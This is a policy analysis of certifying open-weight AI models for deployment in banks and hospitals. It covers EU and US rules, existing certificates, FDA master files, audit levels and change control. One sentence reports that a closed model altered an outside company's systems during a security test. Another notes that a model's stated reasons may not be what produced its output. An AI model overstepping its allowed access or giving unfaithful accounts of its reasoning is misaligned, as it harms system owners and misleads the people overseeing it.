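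As deployer, the bank must also assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. A refused applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision. This explanation is difficult to give when the rating comes from a fine-tuned language model, because the reasons the model writes may not be what produced the rating. The bank should probably use the model to extract facts from the documents and a conventional scorecard to calculate the rating. The combined system would still be high-risk, but an officer could explain the refusal.

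The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, but EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the restriction may still apply to the bank if a loan officer approves every rating without thinking.

As in the US, the rules a hospital faces depend on what its tool does. The discharge-letter tool may well fall outside both medical device law and the Act's list of sensitive uses, while a tool that recommends doses would usually need an outside assessor. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. After that period ends in January 2028, they need a designation under the AI Act. The duties for devices begin about six months later, so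 there could well be a shortage of qualified assessors.

### What the US government tests

The US has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, whether they use an open model, a closed model or other software. Bank supervisors and the FDA have so far issued only the non-binding documents on generative AI described earlier. Federal testing before release is voluntary and concerns national security.

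News reports sometimes treat two separate arrangements as one. In the first, developers sign testing agreements with CAISI, the NIST centre that tested DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. NIST (2026) announced an expansion of these agreements in May. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing happens in classified settings.

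The second is a White House framework that followed an executive order in June. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that it included a 30-day government review before release, with limits on which of the developer's employees could use the model and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would carry out the review with no single agency in charge, so CAISI would not run it alone. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was still settling NIST's role.

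The framework defined the models it covers as closed-source and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The exclusion looked provisional from the start because, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

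No public report since then has confirmed the change, and outsiders can't check the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. The day before, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still didn't know exactly which models the framework covered or who would review them. One source described the definition as "you know what I mean". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, so they may know the least about what a revised version would require, even though they have the most at stake.

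The exclusion can apply to one version of a model but not another. MacCarthy points out that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and that Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the August text, publishing the weights would exclude version 1.2 from the review.

This does little harm to a bank's own deployment, because the framework produces no certificate, the process for measuring hacking ability is classified, and a model's skill at hacking doesn't indicate whether it treats loan applicants fairly. A vendor may truthfully advertise its model as "government-tested" even if the test is irrelevant to the buyer's use.

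CAISI's published assessments of open models are more useful to a bank. Public benchmarks may also help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test from Scale AI that should help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. "CAISSI" is apparently CAISI under a new name.

### What existing certificates cover

A certificate can cover an organisation, a process, a product or a model. Buyers of open models will mostly see certificates for organisations and processes, and sellers don't always make clear what a certificate covers.

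The best-known certificate is for **ISO/IEC 42001**, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation handles AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses the effects of its systems, monitors them and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits each year in between.

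The standard sets no maximum failure rate, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. A company could hold the certificate while its summarising tool missed one allergy in fifty, as long as it had a sound process for finding and handling such errors. That process has some value, because a developer with a named person responsible for fault reports is more likely to respond when a hospital sends one.

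In 2025 IBM announced that Granite was the first open model family to gain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The audit examined the management system under which IBM develops the models, though a buyer could easily take the certificate to mean that an auditor had tested the models and found them safe. IBM could release a new Granite model next year under the same certified system without any auditor having examined that model.

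A buyer should check the scope on the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since it may cover only one product line. The buyer should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company adopted and its reasons for leaving any out. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so certification doesn't give the French bank a presumption of conformity.

**The Joint Commission**, which accredits most American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it. The programme "does not validate or certify individual products or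 tools". The Coalition for Health AI, which helped write the underlying guidance, has published playbooks for hospitals that want to qualify.

The certificate could help a hospital that self-hosts an open model, because much of the necessary work is organisational, such as deciding who monitors the tool and who can switch it off. But a certified hospital may still be using a discharge-letter tool that nobody has tested properly. A vendor might also advertise that certified hospitals use its product, which would prove nothing about the product.

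**Certificates for AI agents** provide more direct evidence about a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard combines a review of the vendor's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent, including attempts to make it leak data or take harmful actions. The results apply only to the configuration tested. If an integrator replaces a certified agent's closed model with a self-hosted open one to save money, the old results no longer describe the agent. Nor does an agent's certificate show that the open model it uses is safe in other products.

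**Security certificates** are older and more common. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security. A SOC 2 report, which is technically an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate, covers the controls around a particular service. Many American hospitals ask their suppliers for HITRUST certificates, and in late 2024 HITRUST added one for the security of deployed AI systems. All three can help a buyer judge whether a supplier will protect patient records, but they don't measure whether a model's answers are correct.

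SOC 2 reports are easy to misapply to open-weight models. Several open developers also run hosted services, and a SOC 2 report on such a service covers controls on the developer's own servers and staff. Those controls don't apply when a bank downloads the weights and runs them itself. If the bank uses a managed host, it needs that host's report instead.

| Certificate or mark | What it covers | What a buyer may wrongly infer |
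|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | An auditor tested the model |
| Joint Commission certification | A healthcare organisation's use of AI | The hospital's AI tools work |
| AIUC-1 | An agent product, as tested | The agent stays safe after a change of model, or the model is safe in other products |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's information security | The model gives safe answers |
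| SOC 2 report | Controls around a service | The same controls protect downloaded weights |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Security of a deployed AI system | The system is clinically accurate |
| CE mark on a credit-scoring tool, from December 2027 | The provider's own declaration about a system | An outside body approved the tool |

A compliance officer can check whether any of these certificates covers a particular model by looking for the hash of the weights, the configuration and the test results. ISO/IEC 42001 and the Joint Commission's certification require none of these, because neither assesses a particular model. If a vendor offers either one as proof that an open model is safe, the bank should ask for the vendor's test results on the exact file it plans to run.

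## How should certification treat open models?

A hospital would learn little from a safety certificate for a set of weights, because its own prompt, filters and documents affect what the finished tool does. A certificate for the finished tool would be much more useful, but the hospital can't produce all the evidence by itself. The most workable arrangement is probably to certify each tool as deployed and have one group test a popular model thoroughly, so that many certificates can cite the results. Most of the policy debate is about a separate question, which is whether a developer should publish dangerous weights at all.

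### Four positions

**Lighter rules for open models.** CDT (2024), a US digital rights group, warned that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. Heavy duties might also stop a university from publishing a model, because giving it away brings in no revenue to pay for audits, and everyone else would lose a model they could inspect. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting them.

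The main objection is that published weights often come with little information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores leading developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. New indicators and newly included companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, may explain some of the fall, but training data was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Supporters of lighter rules could answer the objection by tying the exemption to disclosure. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus would then keep the exemption, while a company that published only weights would have to write the documentation a bank needs.

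One option is to apply the same rules to open and closed models. MacCarthy wants the US government's risk review to cover open models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed FDA-style oversight of the most capable foundation models, with recommendations for each layer of the supply chain. The argument for equal treatment is that a model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on its licence.

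An open developer can't carry out some of the duties that suit a hosted service, such as watching for misuse or withdrawing a faulty version. Regulators can set the same goal for both and accept different ways to reach it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's Code of Practice already does some of this. Because open developers can't easily monitor use, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the firms that build on their models.

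Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer should open a model only as far as it has shown to be safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. Above a set risk threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank vets scientists who want its health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox without downloading the weights.

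The best argument from Özcan and colleagues is that each developer now sets its own risk threshold. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, as the researchers acknowledge, but there was no common test that did.

One leaked copy defeats a restricted tier, and a developer in a country without the rule can ignore it. Özcan and colleagues reply that national AI safety institutes should agree on common tests and thresholds. They admit that access programmes are expensive to run and that some future models may never be safe to open. Tiers still seem the best of these ideas for limiting misuse by strangers, provided the evidence includes tampering tests, which few developers publish. Tiers would do little about failures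 in a bank's own use, and one reserved for researchers might stop the bank from hosting its own copy of the model.

The FDA's discussion paper leans toward **certifying the deployed system**, with its focus on the finished device. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a general reason for this approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where they warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

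The objection to certifying systems is that fifty hospitals using the same model will each repeat much the same tests, and none will see the training data. System certificates also don't stop other people from misusing the weights. Release rules have to address that misuse, but hospitals can avoid most of the duplicate testing if they can share evidence about the model.

### A file that device makers can cite

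The FDA already has a way to share confidential evidence about a component. A company that makes gel capsules may not want drug makers to know its recipe, but the FDA has to know it before it can assess a drug that comes in the capsule. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) uses this example to explain master files, which the FDA may extend to AI models. Under the existing rules for devices, set out in the FDA's *Device Master Files*, it would work roughly like this:

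1. The model's developer sends the FDA a confidential file about the model and receives a reference number.
2. A device maker asks the developer for a letter of authorisation.
3. The device maker puts the letter in its own application.
4. FDA reviewers read the file alongside the application. The device maker never has to see it.

The developer has to tell its clients before it changes the product, and it can't withdraw its authorisation once the FDA has approved a client's device.

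Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a model's file could contain, including the origin of the training data, known failures, health benchmark results for different groups of patients, and commitments about updates. These items cover much of the information a hospital can't get from the weights. Filing wouldn't mean the model was approved, and the device maker would still have to show that its device is safe.

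The proposal may not need a new law, because the master file programme already exists. Innolitics reports that in 2024 FDA staff suggested using it for a model that formed part of another company's device. The FDA has floated a similar idea for models used in drug development. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) notes that the FDA publishes a list of drug master files every quarter, which makes some information about them public, and a secretive developer might dislike even this limited disclosure.

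An open developer might not file. The FDA acknowledges in its paper, as quoted by Innolitics, that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". An open developer has even less, because it may earn nothing from a device maker that downloads its weights. It would have to write a letter for each device maker, and the FDA recommends that foreign companies appoint an American agent. It may also prefer not to put the origins of its training data in writing.

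Filing the letters would give an open-model developer a list of medical users, so it could warn them about a fault. Hosted developers don't need the letters for this.

The FDA doesn't accept a master file unless it contains something that could reasonably count as a trade secret or confidential information. A fully open developer that had published its weights, data and code might have nothing confidential to put in one, but device makers could cite its public documents instead.

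The rules seem to allow a third party to submit a master file. The federal regulations on eCFR define a master file as a reference source that "a person submits to FDA", and the FDA accepts files of laboratory and clinical study data. A group of hospitals could test one exact set of weights on 10,000 private letters, file the method and results, and authorise device makers to cite them. Because the letters are private, the file would meet the confidentiality condition.

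The FDA has also asked whether independent groups could keep private test sets or run part of an assessment, according to Wilson Sonsini. But its proposal for model files mentions only developers and platform providers, so it might not accept a file from a group with no connection to the model. A managed host would be more likely to count as a platform provider.

An outside group could supply test results but not the history of the training data or the developer's private list of known failures. The weights it tested can't change, which would give it an advantage over a hosted model's developer, but it would still have to update its file when someone discovered a new fault in the weights.

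### Precedents for open components

**Encryption software.** US government agencies must use encryption that meets a federal standard, FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests each encryption module, and NIST reviews the results. Open-source components can earn a certificate. OpenSSL (2025) announced that version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, had passed in March 2025, after a process that began in 2022.

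The certificate covers one module of the OpenSSL library. The OpenSSL project tells users to build that module from the exact validated source, but lets them update the rest of the library freely. A hospital could similarly separate the parts of its AI tool that need a certificate from the parts that don't.

Other companies can certify the open code too. Reznik's *Leveraging OpenSSL* describes how the software company Red Hat obtained its own certificates for a slightly modified version. For components that generate randomness, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* allows a certificate marked "Open for reuse", which any vendor can rely on without asking the holder. Allowing similar reuse of test results on open weights would save a lot of work.

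The drawback is that certification lags behind security fixes. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists six security flaws that became known after version 3.1.2 and affect the certified part of the library, although one affects only a newer version. The fixes are all in versions without a certificate, so a firm that has to use certified encryption keeps the old module and relies on workarounds. A hospital could similarly have a certified model with a known fault and a corrected model that it isn't allowed to use.

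ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS certification can easily cost over $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. An 18-month certification of Kimi K2 that started on its release in July 2025 would finish in January 2027. Since releasing K2, Moonshot has released K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro.

The comparison with encryption fails for models because a laboratory can check an encryption algorithm against the known correct output for each input, but a discharge letter has no single correct summary. A model's faults also aren't confined to one small module. The comparison works much better for the ordinary software around a model. For example, a program that checks each summary against the patient's recorded allergies has right answers, so a laboratory could certify it once for many hospitals.

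Medical device makers have long used components that weren't designed for medicine, such as the Linux operating system. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, classifies these as "software of unknown provenance". The standard requires nothing of the component's author, but the device maker has to record the exact version. For riskier software, the device maker also has to specify what the component must do and check any published list of known faults.

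This is therefore the closest fit for an open model whose developer won't cooperate, but it depends on a fault list, which open models rarely have. Reports of a model's failures are scattered across research papers, online forums and other hospitals' logs. Device makers can also often isolate a doubtful component from the parts that affect safety, which isn't possible when that component generates the summary.

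The EU Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Most of its duties start in December 2027. A company that sells a product must check the open-source components inside it. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written.

The law puts much lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open software over the long term without selling it. A steward needs a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, who can't fine it. The Commission may also create voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others attest to the security of an open component.

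An open model could benefit from a steward, such as a hospital association, that would maintain the fault list that is now missing, run shared tests and publish an attestation for each version. But the steward couldn't repair the model the way a software foundation repairs code. A programmer can often find the line that causes a vulnerability and change it. To stop a model from omitting allergies, somebody has to retrain it, usually without the original data, and then test everything again. Another limitation is that the Act is about cybersecurity, and a secure tool can still omit an allergy.

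### What auditors can learn from weights alone

Certificates could at least state how much the auditor was able to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors at the lowest level accept most of what the company tells them and look for glaring problems. At the second level, they check samples of evidence directly, which can expose carelessness or selective reporting. The third is meant to catch most concealment, and the fourth should detect deliberate deception even by a well-funded company.

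The cost estimates in the table are theirs, and they describe these as highly uncertain. The third column is inferred from the access each level requires.

| Level | Rough cost | What downloaded weights allow | What only the company can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | Private tests and attempts to break the model, with or without filters | Earlier versions, staff interviews, unpublished details of safety decisions |
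| 2. Moderate | $1 million or more | Study of the model's internals and tests with its safeguards removed | Samples of training data and logs, computing records, past incidents |
| 3. High | Several million dollars a year | Unlimited study of the released model | All training data, unreleased models, a continuous view of decisions |
| 4. Very high | Several million dollars a year | Nothing more | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams |

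The levels describe an audit of the company, so an auditor who has only the weights can do deeper technical work than the first level requires and still not qualify for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for any developer within about a year of the frontier, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that "most advanced" might mean within three months of the frontier, which would put Moonshot right at the cutoff.

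They consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, but a hospital doesn't need either. Much of the extra work at those levels concerns things like secret training runs and hidden internal systems, which matter to governments but hardly affect the discharge summaries a model writes.

Self-hosting also makes it much easier to confirm that the model auditors tested is the one in use. At the second level, auditors have to develop statistical signatures to do this, whereas a hospital that hosts its own model only has to compare two hashes.

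The most useful evidence a developer can give a hospital about itself is where its training data came from and its record of past incidents. The developer could put both in a master file without opening its offices to auditors, but someone would still have to check that they were accurate.

### A certificate for one configuration

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes an open model to summarise discharge letters and asks an outside laboratory to certify the tool. No certificate sold today requires all the entries in the following table, but none of them is technically difficult to provide.

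| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the developer's original file and the hospital's fine-tuned file |
| Precision | 8-bit weights and an uncompressed cache |
| Prompt and settings | Full text of the system prompt, its hash, the temperature and the server software's version |
| Guards | Hash and threshold of the guard model; version of the allergy-checking program |
| Stated use | Drafting summaries of typed English letters for adult patients, with a nurse checking each one |
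| Not covered | Handwritten scans, children's letters, advice on doses |
| Result | No omitted allergies in 3,000 unrelated letters, measured before the nurse's check; 95% upper limit of 1 in 1,000 |
| Testing history | Every attempt, including failures, and how the laboratory graded the answers |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or an earlier change outside the agreed plan |

The "not covered" row matters as much as the result. NIST's *Certificate #4985*, for OpenSSL, has a printed caveat that the minimum strength of the keys the module generates is not assured, so a buyer can see at once what the laboratory didn't promise.

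The hospital's server could compare the hashes each time it starts and stop if one has changed. That would catch a replaced file but not a change in use, such as a ward starting to scan handwritten letters into the tool. Someone has to check that the use still matches the certificate, perhaps by sampling incoming letters each month.

The certificate should also separate evidence about the original weights from evidence about the finished tool. Another hospital that uses the same original weights can reuse only the evidence about those weights.

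### What happens after a change

Brundage and colleagues argue for live certification, in which a certificate automatically loses its force when the facts behind it change. A material change would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change for AI.

The hospital and the laboratory could agree on some of this in advance. The FDA's change control plans work this way for devices. Hall Render notes that a plan has to describe changes beforehand, but changes to generative AI are hard to predict. A plan is therefore safest when it limits the kind of change and requires the changed tool to pass a fixed test.

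Suppose the hospital adds a hundred-word limit on summaries to its prompt. Tests of the original weights would still be valid, but the allergy test would need to be repeated. The plan could let the hospital change its name or a heading in the prompt after a quick comparison of old and new answers. Adding or changing any instruction that affects length or content should require the full allergy test.

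The plan could allow quarterly fine-tuning on new letters, with the same method and a fixed amount of data. But it shouldn't certify the training method itself, because repeat runs on the same data can weaken refusals by different amounts. Each new model file therefore needs its own hash and must pass the tests for both refusals and allergies.

No plan should cover a switch to a different base model, even when the new model comes from the same developer. The hospital needs a new certificate, but it can keep its letters, pass marks and monitoring arrangements, so the second certificate should cost less than the first.

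Smaller changes also need an answer in the plan.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| A stricter guard threshold | Yes, after a check for false alarms |
| A looser guard threshold | Only within a range the laboratory has already tested |
| A newly compressed file | Yes, if the plan names the format and the new file passes every test |
| Corrected weights from the developer | Only as an emergency measure, with a full test to follow |
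| A new letter template | Yes, after a test on letters in that template |
| Use on children's letters | No, because the stated use has changed |

Repeated testing can fail a good tool by chance. Suppose the hospital's tool omits an allergy once in 10,000 letters, ten times better than the certificate claims. It has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 letters without a failure, but only a 30% chance of doing so four quarters in a row, so it would probably lose its certificate within a year.

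The laboratory can fix this by using more letters and allowing a few failures. With 6,300 letters and up to two failures, a pass still supports a limit of 1 in 1,000. The same tool would pass each quarter about 97% of the time, and all four quarters about 90%. The letters should be new each quarter, or the hospital may tune the tool to the test. Marking the correct allergies at two minutes a letter would take 210 hours of staff time every quarter, which few small hospitals could manage alone.

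**Urgent repairs.** A plan also has to avoid the problem that OpenSSL's users face. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) describes separate revalidation routes for different changes to encryption modules, including one for fixing known vulnerabilities. NIST's programme can also leave a flawed module's certificate active while it reviews the correction. For a hospital, it would be safer to give the corrected version a provisional certificate instead, for, say, 30 days. The hospital could then use that version, with extra checks by nurses, while the laboratory finished testing.

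### Who pays, who is liable and who gains

Sharing the cost makes testing affordable. If an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, fifty hospitals would each pay $6,000 to $12,000. But another hospital could wait for the results and use them without paying. A confidential master file partly solves this, because the group that filed it can charge for each letter of authorisation, but patients and researchers couldn't check the results. A public body could instead pay for the tests and publish the results, which would be better if any government were willing to fund it.

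Developers could pay for their own audits, but an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and at the third level they would bar the audited company from funding the audit. A hospital that pays a laboratory to certify the hospital's own tool creates the same conflict on a smaller scale. Publishing every failed certification attempt would help.

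**Liability.** A certificate wouldn't make the developer responsible for a missed allergy. Open licences usually disclaim any warranty, and under the FDA's proposal the device maker would remain responsible for the finished device even if it relied on a master file.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. A hospital that builds a tool only for its own staff may face ordinary negligence claims instead. A certificate would help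 the hospital show it had taken care, but only if it had kept to the certified configuration.

Auditors may also want protection. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour for those who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as it doesn't leave a gap in liability. That condition matters because a laboratory's certificates would be worth less if nobody could sue it for carelessness.

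Mandatory company audits would favour large developers, because a $300,000 fee is minor for OpenAI or Alibaba but could be prohibitive for a university. Slow certification would also favour companies that release models rarely and support them for years. This would have some benefit for hospitals, which tend to need models that change rarely and have long-term support.

Exempting open models wouldn't necessarily protect competition either. NTIA warned that open weights alone can make a market look competitive while a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff.

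Certifying the deployed system moves the burden from small developers to small deployers. A large bank can spread the cost of a testing team across dozens of tools, while a rural hospital may have only one tool. A managed host could certify one configuration and offer it to many hospitals, each of which would then test only its own letters and working practices. The hospitals would have to accept the host's prompt and its schedule for changes, and would give up some of the control that drew them to open weights.
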